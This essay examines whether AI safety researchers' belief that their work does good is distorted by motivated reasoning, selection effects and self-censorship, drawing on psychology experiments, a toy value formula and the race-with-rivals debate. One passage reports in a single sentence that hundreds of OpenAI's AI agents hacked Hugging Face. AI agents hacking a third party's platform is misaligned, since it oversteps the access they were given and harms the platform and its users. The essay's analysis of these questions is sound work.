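# Motivated reasoning and selection effects in AI safety practitioners' judgments of whether their own work does good

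## The question and three ways an answer can be distorted

AI safety is research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is done inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the rest is done at nonprofits and universities. People in and around the field disagree about whether the work makes AI safer. Some think it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, while others think it helps the labs build dangerous systems sooner and that the world would be better off if the people doing it stopped.

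Friends, critics and job candidates ask AI safety researchers whether their work does good. The researchers know the work best and also have the most at stake in the answer. Most say it does. Whether an outsider should believe them depends partly on how they reached that view.

A practitioner is someone who does the work being judged, whether at a lab, a nonprofit or a university. The sign of a piece of work is whether its total effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), whatever the size of that effect. Work is net positive if it does more good than harm compared with what would have happened without it. If a researcher resigns and someone less careful takes the job, the researcher's work should be compared with the replacement's work rather than with no work at all.

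The question is also narrower than whether AI is dangerous. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the summer of 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that many of his former colleagues "are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". He describes safety researchers at the companies as feeling caught, because if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, but if it carries on, they risk taking part in enormous harm. People in that position can believe both that AI may kill everyone and that their own job is net positive, and they often took the job because of that fear.

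Public statements from lab staff need the same careful reading. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. A person can sign such a statement without thinking their own work does harm.

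### What the work consists of

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. They aim to prevent misalignment, which the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio describes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) as AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. Interpretability researchers instead study the very large set of learned numbers that makes up a neural network, and try to work out what those numbers compute and why they led to a given answer.

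The field includes much more than these two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, has one chapter on assessing risk and another on developing trustworthy systems, from specifying a system's purpose to verifying that it works as specified. Lab safety teams do some of all this, along with work that only a lab needs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists threat modelling, company policies for releasing new models safely, and security against theft of a model's learned parameters.

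### How it can help and how it can harm

The argument for safety work is that if powerful AI is coming whatever any single researcher does, someone should work out how to make it do what people intend and how to catch it when it doesn't. The 80,000 Hours guide adds that people inside a lab have stronger models, more computing power and better access to the staff whose decisions they hope to improve. Good practice can also spread between companies. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and the guide says this seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar frameworks the following year.

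The harm could come about in several ways, but people most often discuss the risk that alignment research speeds up AI development. A model that does what its users ask is a better product, so alignment research brings in customers and investment, which fund capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful). The guide's example is RLHF, which has helped developers control their models but has arguably sped up the whole field, leaving less time to deal with the risks. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance. Interpretability research may speed up development too, since an engineer who understands how a network works is better placed to build a stronger one.

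Alignment work can also increase risk in a less obvious way, by affecting the decision to release a system. The AI researcher David Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger" in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful while remaining untrustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge.

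An example with invented numbers shows how this can turn a benefit into a harm. Suppose a company will release a system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster but not one with a 20% chance, and its safety team reduces the risk from 20% to 5%. The system is four times safer, but the public, which faced no risk from it while the company held it back, now faces a 5% risk. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research cut the public's risk from 20% to 5%. Whether the research helped or harmed the public depends on what the company would have done without it, and a researcher can do excellent technical work without ever learning that.

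A respected safety team also makes a lab look responsible. Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that this helps the lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and market to consumers. Ellen also worries that research into dangerous capabilities gives colleagues ideas for building them. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology goes further in an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, arguing that frontier models are unsafe by design and that technical methods for programming safety into them add only a "safety veneer". A commenter under Ellen's post gave the usual reply that if safety-minded people turn these jobs down, less skilled and less worried people will fill them, and the labs will still improve their image almost as well.

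### Why practitioners get so little feedback

In most skilled work, results eventually correct people's opinions. A weather forecaster, for example, finds out the next morning whether the forecast was right. Safety practitioners also get plenty of feedback on whether their techniques work. They can see whether a model has stopped explaining how to make a weapon, or whether a monitoring tool catches a planted fault. But this feedback doesn't show them whether the world is better off because those techniques exist.

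The largest harms at issue lie in the future, so most of the outcome that would help show whether the work does more good than harm is still far off. It will also happen only once, so no one can compare it with what would have happened without the alignment teams. Even people who live through the outcome might not be able to tell whether the work helped. If a catastrophe came in 2035, the work might have delayed it from 2032 or brought it forward from 2040. If none ever came, the work might have prevented it, or there might have been nothing to prevent.

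Practitioners could look for an earlier signal, such as whether a lab builds their method into its next product. But supporters and critics of the work both predict adoption, so it doesn't help decide between them. Supporters take it as evidence that safety research is reaching the systems that matter, while critics take it as evidence that safety research helps sell products. RLHF has been adopted about as widely as anyone could hope for an alignment method, yet in the 2024 update of its guide, 80,000 Hours still called it very controversial which alignment research had reduced risk and which had increased it.

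Comparing labs doesn't help much either, because there are only a handful of frontier labs, they differ in dozens of ways besides their safety work, and serious incidents are still few. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic had not had an incident that severe. Its safety team may deserve some credit for that, but Benton, who had just left the team, put the difference down partly to luck.

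So a practitioner who is wrong about whether their work does good or harm can go a whole career without an event that reveals the mistake. There is little evidence to correct the effect of other influences on their opinion, such as pay, friendships and years already spent on the work.

### Bending, filtering and silence

Suppose a lab forms a safety team of 30 people. At the start, its members weigh the arguments as fairly as anyone can, and 18 think their work is net positive while 12 think it is net negative. The 12 took the job for the salary, out of curiosity, or to see for themselves. Two years later, a journalist asks the team whether its work does good, and 90% of the replies are yes. Nothing relevant has come to light in the meantime. The team could have reached that figure in different ways.

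Perhaps nine of the twelve doubters changed their minds through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. They like their colleagues, they have mortgages, and they look harder for flaws in arguments against the work than in arguments for it. All thirty people answer the journalist sincerely, and 27 say yes. Bengio (2026) says in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that he engaged in motivated reasoning about his own research.

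Or perhaps the staff changed, but nobody changed their mind. Nine of the doubters resigned, and the lab replaced them from its pool of applicants. The applicants all thought well of the work, because people who think badly of it tend not to apply. Again, 27 of the 30 say yes. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to people's views filters which people an outsider observes. The filter can act when people join, when they leave, or both.

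Or the same thirty people are still there, with the opinions they started with, but ten of the doubters don't reply. The journalist receives twenty answers, eighteen of them yes. This can happen without anyone lying. A doubter may stay silent because they signed a contract, hope for a promotion, or don't want to insult their colleagues.

The journalist sees 90% in every case. Two secret ballots, one of the present team and one of the original thirty wherever they now work, would tell the cases apart:

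| What happened | Yes answers to the journalist | Secret ballot, present team | Secret ballot, original thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments bent | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 yes | 27 of 30 yes |
| Membership changed | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 yes | 18 of 30 yes |
| Doubters kept quiet | 18 of 20 | 18 of 30 yes | 18 of 30 yes |

Promising confidentiality to current team members encourages those with unspoken doubts to voice them, but it doesn't address the other two distortions. Detecting a change in membership requires finding the people who left. People who never applied are harder to find because nobody keeps a list of them.

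Bending is the hardest of the three to detect. Both ballots come back at 27, and the shift shows only if somebody recorded what the thirty believed at the start. Even that record wouldn't prove distortion, because it would look the same if nine doubters had learned something true and reassuring inside the lab. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this possibility when it warns job candidates about the influence of colleagues, who might change their minds with good arguments. An outsider can ask what new facts the converts point to, and whether they hold favourable arguments to the same standard as hostile ones. Doubts that return once a person has left and has nothing at stake are also some evidence of bending, though most people who leave go on to another job with stakes of its own.

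Real cases mix these distortions, and people can be silent to different degrees. A copy of the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier", saved by a GitHub user when the statement came out, contains 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Nearly a quarter of the signatories were willing to have their view counted but not to be named, even though Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement. Employees who agreed with the statement but didn't sign it don't appear in any count. Leaving a company doesn't always free people to talk, either. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreements existed.

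### Distorted is not the same as wrong

The imaginary team's 90% may still be right. The original split of 18 to 12 was fair, but that doesn't make it accurate. If the work is net positive, the nine who changed their minds moved from a false belief to a true one for bad reasons. Similarly, a smoke-alarm salesman has a strong incentive to believe that smoke alarms save lives, and that belief is true. But the distortions make the team's agreement weaker evidence. If pay or recruitment would have produced 27 yeses whether or not the work was net positive, an outsider learns very little from them and has to go back to the arguments.

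The same goes for people who think the work does harm. Someone who has spent years telling researchers to stay out of the labs, and whose donors and friends agree, has reasons to want lab safety work to be worthless. If that person changes their mind and takes a lab job, the remaining critics look as united as before. A campaign group employee who comes to respect a lab's alignment team may find it awkward to say so at work.

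Critics can have concrete interests in the answer. Bengio's essay urging safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs also presents LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He tells his readers that what LawZero lacks is time and people like them. He may well be right about the labs, but he is also trying to recruit the staff he urges to leave. Career advisers have a stake too. 80,000 Hours lists lab jobs on its job board, and when Ellen objected, a staff member replied that lab work, even outside safety, can be the best career step for some readers. It is hard to find anyone who is well informed about whether this work does more good than harm and has no stake in the answer, because most informed people learned about it by working in the field.

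## How wanting a conclusion changes the weighing of evidence

People can't believe something just because it would be convenient. A safety researcher would see at once what was wrong with concluding that their work does good because they have a mortgage to pay. In *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, Epley and Gilovich (2016) describe preferences as affecting beliefs through "reasoning in the service of some self-interest". People still look at evidence and weigh arguments, so the conclusion feels earned.

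The standard account of how this happens comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Her paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer, though a person can have both at once. Wanting to be accurate leads people to use the memories and rules of inference that seem most appropriate, whereas wanting a particular answer leads them to use those most likely to produce it.

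### From a wish to a belief

Suppose an alignment researcher reads an essay arguing that RLHF did more to sell chatbots than to make anyone safer, and wants the essay to be wrong. That wish can affect what the researcher remembers. They might recall the afternoon when a colleague's monitoring tool caught a serious fault, but not the safety technique that the product team turned into a selling point. Kunda describes experiments in which she and two colleagues led some students to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was, then asked for memories of their own behaviour. Those who thought introversion desirable recalled more introverted memories, and in a further study they recalled them faster. The students weren't lying, since most people have memories of both kinds, but they had no way to notice that they would have recalled different ones if given a different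 instruction.

People also hold welcome and unwelcome claims to different standards. In Gilovich's shorthand, they ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim and whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. Either question is reasonable if a person asks it of every claim. But a safety researcher might check the sources of an essay hostile to their work, find a misleading graph and stop taking the essay seriously, yet never check a friendly essay that contains a graph just as bad.

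People also choose when to stop looking for arguments, which can bias their conclusion even if they weigh each argument fairly. Suppose arguments arrive one at a time, all of equal weight and each as likely to favour the work as to count against it. A researcher who always reads five will find a majority in favour half the time. A researcher who stops as soon as the favourable arguments are ahead, or after five if that never happens, will finish with them ahead 69% of the time. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls such stopping "freezing". Kunda thinks it is only part of the explanation, because wanting a conclusion can also make people think for longer or use different rules of inference from the start.

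In Kunda's account, motivated reasoning has a limit, because people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer and give up the conclusion if they can't. She and her colleagues also ran the personality experiment on students chosen for being clearly extraverted or clearly introverted. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the better trait, but the extraverts still rated themselves far above the introverts, because the students' memories limited how far the wish could shift their ratings.

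The vaguer the question, the more room people have to reach the conclusion they want. Kunda cites research by David Dunning and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings, such as sensitivity, and that the tendency shrinks when they have to use a specific definition. "Does your work do more good than harm?" is vague in the same way. A researcher can count a lab's good reputation as a benefit, a harm or irrelevant, and can defend any of these. A more specific question, such as "Did your method help the company release its last model sooner?", leaves much less room for interpretation.

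### The same pattern without a motive

Our alignment researcher might not wish for any particular conclusion. Perhaps the essay's author has been careless before, and the researcher is right to be suspicious. In the 1970s, psychologists raised this objection to research on motivated reasoning as a whole, arguing that people may draw self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions look more plausible given what they already believe. Kunda calls this the most damaging criticism the field faced.

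Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand renewed the objection in 2020, against research on political reasoning. Researchers in that field typically show Democrats and Republicans the same evidence and find that each group rates evidence more favorably when it suits its party. But the groups already had different beliefs about the issue and about whom to trust, so they would have disagreed about the evidence even if nobody cared which party was right. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) similarly argue that the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change fits equally well with people who are trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible.

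An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Ana and Tom both think there is a 50% chance that a lab's safety work does harm. A critic then publishes a report saying that it does. They agree that a careful critic would say so 90% of the time if the work were harmful and 10% of the time if it weren't, and that a careless critic would always say so. But Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that this critic is careful, while Tom thinks the chance is only 20%.

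For Ana, the chance of seeing such a report is 0.91 if the work is harmful and 0.19 if it isn't. The report is therefore about 4.8 times as probable if the work is harmful, a figure called the likelihood ratio, and her estimate of the chance that the work is harmful should rise from 50% to 83%. Tom's figures are 0.98 and 0.82, so his ratio is about 1.2 and his estimate should rise only to 54%. Tom has followed the rules of probability exactly and has no stake in the answer, but an onlooker would think he was dismissing bad news.

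This means Tom's reaction to the report is no evidence of bias, though he may have come to distrust the critic through motivated reasoning years ago. The same applies when lab staff dismiss a critic's post or critics dismiss a lab's safety report.

An experimenter can avoid the objection by assigning the motive at random. If a coin flip determines who argues which side, the two groups start with the same beliefs and the same trust in sources on average, so a systematic difference between them afterwards must come from the side they were given.

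Another way to rule out prior beliefs as the explanation is to give people a message that carries no information about whether its source is truthful. The experimenter asks people for an estimate that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, then gives them a message that the true answer is higher. The message comes either from a source that always tells the truth or from one that always lies, and people have to judge which. By their own estimate, both sources were equally likely to send that message, so receiving it shouldn't change how much they trust the source. People still tend to trust the message more when they would like it to be true.

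### One lawsuit, two sides

The best-known experiments with randomly assigned roles use a single lawsuit. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995) used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. Each subject played the motorcyclist or the driver and read the same 27 pages of testimony, knowing their opponent had them too. Subjects guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned a small bonus if they came within $5,000. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

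Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which collects the results of many such experiments, reports that knowing the roles in advance raised the plaintiff's guess relative to the defendant's by $25,491, most of the award. Pairs who knew their roles from the start were also less likely to settle, even though every pair bargained over the same file for the same stakes. The economist David Autor (2006), in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the design rests on the hypothesis that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made.

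*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested whether the bias could be removed, using the same lawsuit and 49 pairs of business students. In the ordinary version, plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by $21,783 on average, and nine of 26 pairs (35%) failed to settle. In the other version, subjects read the file and then had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The average gap was only $4,676, and one of 23 pairs (4%) failed to settle.

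The students who wrote these lists had no new information, only the weaknesses already in the file, which suggests that people in the ordinary version had overlooked them. A general warning about the bias works less well. In earlier research by the same group, people who were told about the bias expected it in their opponents but still showed it themselves. The samples are small, though, and the $4,676 figure has a standard error of $6,091, so the exercise may have removed the bias entirely or left much of it in place.

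*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment and got largely similar results, but Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the average effect was about half the original size.

### Law students and debaters

Business students in mock lawsuits are very different from professionals who argue for a living. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied a closer group, 391 law students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they acted out a Supreme Court hearing on insider trading, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one sitting as a judge. Afterwards they all predicted, in an anonymous survey, who would win. Of the students who had argued for the government, 50% predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the judges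 and 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. In most classes, the students had received their roles less than an hour earlier.

Spamann reminded some of the students at the start of the survey that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. He also points out that an average gap of 30 points could mean that every student leaned a little, or that 70% of them weren't biased at all.

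Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 highly skilled debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and each team has 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that factual statements helpful to one side were true. In a debate on whether to regret free movement within the European Union, for instance, one statement concerned the share of British people who saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters could win money for accurate estimates.

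Schwardmann and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2022) studied how being assigned a side affected the beliefs of debaters at competitions. Before they knew their sides, those who would argue for the motion and those who would argue against it held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for the motion thought the factual statements that favored it were about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters arguing against it did. An hour of hearing the other side's best arguments narrowed the gap only to about 5 points. Debaters were also more confident that their side would win in other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the result. But when they divided money between charities before the debate, the side they were about to argue had no clear effect. Overall, the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory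 studies. Raising the prize for accuracy tenfold at two of the competitions had no detectable effect on the bias in factual beliefs.

It may have come too late to help, because by the time the debaters filled in their surveys, they had already spent a quarter of an hour looking for arguments on one side. Kunda reports experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people showed less bias if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments to others. People who learned this only after seeing the evidence were no less biased than usual.

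Randomly assigning debaters to a side gives them a reason to want that side to win, but it also gives them the task of building its case. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters had collected more arguments for their own side and that this explained part of the shift in their beliefs. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because, in courtroom experiments by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, the bias persisted after people left the role and no longer had anything to gain from it. So random assignment answers the objection about prior beliefs, but it can't show that wanting to win caused the bias. People may have treated the arguments they had prepared as representative of all the evidence.

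Bias can come from wanting to win or from having built one side's case for years. The difference matters little to an outsider deciding how far to trust someone's judgment, since the judgment is biased either way, but it matters more for the remedy. A researcher who quits and gives up all financial interest in the lab should soon lose a bias that came only from wanting to win, but will still be influenced at the next job by arguments built up over years.

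Professional training doesn't seem to prevent motivated reasoning. The law article *More Than a Feelin'* reports that expert psychologists, given the same facts about a criminal defendant, assign higher risk scores if they believe the prosecution hired them than if they believe the defence did.

### How unwelcome news fades

Bad news may change a person's opinion only for a while. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people an intelligence test and then feedback on how they had done compared with others. Good and bad news both changed people's opinions of their own performance at first. A month later, the good news still had its effect, but much of the effect of the bad news had gone. People were also worse at recalling the bad news.

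Different starting beliefs don't easily explain this. Someone who distrusted the feedback should have discounted it at once, but these people accepted it and then drifted back toward their earlier beliefs. Paying them for accurate beliefs reduced the drift, so at least some of them could still recall the feedback when they had a reason to try.

A rival explanation is that people form biased beliefs because they like thinking about pleasant things, not because they want to reach a particular conclusion. In experiments by Conlon, people chose which of their past experiences to think about again, and they preferred the pleasant ones. A week later, they remembered those experiences best. They did not correct for this when forming their beliefs, which were too optimistic even when they could earn money by being accurate.

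A safety team can easily fall into the same habit of repeating the evidence that favours it. It tells new recruits, talk audiences and readers of its annual reviews about the dangerous behaviour it caught before a release. Nobody retells the week when someone argued convincingly that the team's main result had mostly helped the sales department. Two years later, the team remembers the catch much better than the argument, so even an honest member who weighs the evidence from memory will overestimate how much good the team has done. Critics who keep retelling the labs' worst incidents will make the opposite mistake.

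### From assigned sides to chosen ones

Practising lawyers' forecasts lean towards their own clients, but Spamann notes that this proves little on its own, because lawyers choose whom to work for. Safety researchers at labs such as Anthropic also choose their jobs, so the gap in opinion between lab staff and the labs' critics is very weak evidence of how much motivated reasoning goes on in either camp.

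The experiments apply to much of researchers' work. Someone who writes a grant proposal, gives a recruiting talk or answers a hostile post is preparing one side of a case, as the debaters did, and usually for much longer than their 15 minutes. So is a campaigner who writes essays urging researchers to leave the labs. An engineer who never has to defend the work in public is probably less exposed to this bias than either of them. Being clever and used to argument is only a partial defence, since more experienced debaters showed less bias about facts but were just as overconfident about the strength of their side.

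The size of the effect is much harder to carry over to AI safety researchers. The two sides in the debates differed by 7 points, so each had moved only three or four points from a neutral person's view. A shift that small could raise a researcher's estimate that their work does good from 48% to just over 50%, but it couldn't make a doubter 90% sure. Years in one role might bias someone much more than 15 minutes would, but there is little evidence that the bias grows over time. Spamann's students were about as biased after half an hour in a role as after five days, and he cites research by Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin that found a similar bias in students who had typically spent more than 30 hours on a case. However, all of those students could forget the case when the term ended, and the debaters drew a new side every round, whereas a researcher may defend the same work for a decade.

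The lawsuit experiments suggest that it matters when a researcher formed an opinion. Many researchers read the arguments for and against lab safety work before they applied for a job, which makes them a little like the subjects who read the file before they learned their side. Any notes they made then about what they thought are probably worth more than what they say now about the same arguments. Those notes aren't neutral, since some of the researchers were already hoping for the job. They also can't cover later events, such as a lab's latest safety results or accident, which the researchers had to judge when they already had a side.

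## The assumptions that decide whether the work helps or harms

Many AI lab staff say publicly that they are frightened, which suggests that pay doesn't simply make people deny that AI is dangerous. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X the next day that Coxon was correct (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than any person.

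Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, called the company "very good" in an undated forum comment, but added, "I work at Anthropic, so take that as you will". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, he describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". According to Thompson (2026) in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Hubinger worries instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own stronger successors.

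Others inside the labs share his view. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for an Axios report that November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A reporter who looks for worried staff will find them, so we can't tell from the article what share of employees feel this way.

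People often take safety jobs because they fear AI. But a researcher who believes "this could kill everyone" needs further assumptions about what would happen without their work to conclude that "my work here does good". The most common one, as Stanciuc describes it, is that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least, so nobody at the labs thinks they can do it. Motivated reasoning could affect only these assumptions, which are much harder to check, and leave the researcher's fear of AI unchanged.

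### A toy formula

An invented formula shows how much depends on them:

value = b − h(1 − r)

Here b is the safety benefit of a piece of work, h is the harm it does by speeding up capabilities, and r is the share of that harm that would happen anyway because others would do the same thing. Suppose b is 4 and h is 10, in arbitrary units. If r is 0.7, the work adds 3 units of harm, so its value is 4 − 3 = +1. If r is 0.5, it adds 5 units and its value is −1. The work does net harm when r is below 1 − b/h, which is 0.6 in this example.

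No one can measure r that precisely, because it depends on what rivals, investors and governments would have done in circumstances that never occurred. One researcher could estimate it at 0.7 and another at 0.5, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

Small errors also add up when they all point the same way. Suppose the true values are b = 4, h = 10 and r = 0.55, so the work is worth −0.5. A researcher who overrates b and r by 10% and underrates h by 10% will calculate 4.4 − 9 × 0.395, or about +0.8. If r is really 0.65, the work is worth +0.5, but a critic who makes the opposite errors will get about −1. The debaters in the last section shifted their beliefs by only a few percentage points, but several shifts of roughly that size would be enough to change the sign here.

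### Who would do it instead

The replacement argument is often good when applied to a single employee. If an engineer on a product team resigns, the lab will hire another and the product will probably still ship. A commenter on *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* applied the argument to capabilities jobs, saying that a safety-minded person who takes one does work that someone else would have done about as well, and takes a place that would otherwise go to someone less worried.

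Replacement applies to benefits too, but the toy formula counts all of b, as if nobody else would have done any of the useful work. If s is the share of the benefit that would have happened anyway, the value becomes b(1 − s) − h(1 − r). Suppose a replacement would have done 70% of the good and 70% of the harm. With b = 4 and h = 10, the value is 1.2 − 3 = −1.8, whereas the original formula gave +1. When s and r are equal, replacement can shrink the total effect but can't change its sign.

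A researcher who argues that someone else would otherwise do their job has to explain why that person would cause the same harm but not bring the same benefit. The explanation can be a good one, since most competent engineers can make a model more useful, while fewer people would notice a subtle flaw in a safety test or insist on delaying a launch because of it. But it also flatters the researcher, because it implies that only their good contributions are hard to replace. Experience rarely corrects it, because no one sees what the lab's alternative hire would have done.

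The high salaries also suggest that researchers are hard to replace, because a lab wouldn't otherwise pay so much. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews lab researchers off the record, told Qureshi in a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours that AI talent is extremely scarce, as the salaries show. Sun also found that one of researchers' reasons for building AI despite their fears is techno-determinism, the belief that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does. That belief amounts to setting r at 1, which means the work can't be harmful however large h is.

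The answer also depends on how many people are deciding. Remmelt Ellen, who wrote the post, objected to treating a lab job as a purely individual choice. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, Ellen argued, a community would notice and might start to restrict the labs' work. Two hundred resignations may change a great deal even if one would change almost nothing. An employee deciding whether to quit can reasonably use the r for one person, but an adviser whose readers include thousands of possible applicants can't.

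How much a pause would achieve depends on r. In a hypothetical example, if a lab held back its next model for 40 days and dangerous capabilities arrived only four days later than they otherwise would have, nine-tenths of the delay would be lost and r would be 0.9.

In one forecast, though, a pause delays AI by more than its own length. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate the effect of requiring companies to wait before using a new AI model for their own research. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a rule for AI companies generally. That breadth may matter, because rivals could overtake a company that waited alone. These delays are forecasts, and nobody has yet observed one.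 Still, a researcher who says "it would happen anyway" needs to specify which decision they mean, and whether one company or all of them would make it.

### The race with rivals and with China

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the geopolitical form of the race argument, that not building AI may simply leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason. If a less careful company or a hostile government really would build the same systems within months, a careful lab that quits loses its influence and saves almost no one. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's first essay, reports Anthropic's own version of the argument, that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating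 the missing wider deliberation.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

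Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that pausing is infeasible. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China, so they disagree mainly about whether to stop first. Neither can point to a past negotiation over anything much like superintelligence, and a reader's estimate of r here is largely a guess about what the Chinese government would do.

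The race argument is convenient because, if it is right, building is a duty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public based on a claimed $30 trillion market. It would have been awkward to conclude then that the company should stop. The argument may still be right, and Amodei does ask in his essays for limits that would cost Anthropic money if governments imposed them.

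The argument is weaker between American companies. Bengio reports that each one believes it must develop the technology before the others because only it would deploy it morally. They can't all be right, yet each has reached the conclusion that lets it carry on. So when a lab's staff say theirs is the careful one, the statement alone is very little evidence. An outsider should look at what the lab has done differently from its rivals.

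Staff at a leading lab face another problem if they believe that their company can't slow the race but can make it safer. Amodei calls the second idea the "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company sets an example and market pressure makes others follow. He admits that the strategy works better for the company in front, but that being in front "also accelerates the field". In the toy formula, a lab with enough influence to give it a large b probably has enough to lower r as well. A researcher who assumes the lab has a great deal of influence when estimating b, but hardly any when estimating r, is making incompatible assumptions about the same company.

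### Influence from inside

Many safety researchers expect to do good by influencing decisions as well as by writing papers. The commenter who defended lab jobs argued that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so if a lab employs persuasive people who worry about AI risk, their colleagues will become more worried too. Engineers outside the safety team may be especially persuasive, because colleagues expect safety researchers to raise concerns.

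Amodei describes a similar effect between companies. When candidates say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for a lab to change its rivals, and it is more specific than most claims about influence. But it is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy are better evidence, since outsiders can read them.

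Commercial pressure limits how far persuasion can go. Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would do them too much harm. Several of the employees who spoke to Mills thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. Ellen adds that managers can tell safety researchers to do work they never agreed to do, and that those who refuse can lose their jobs.

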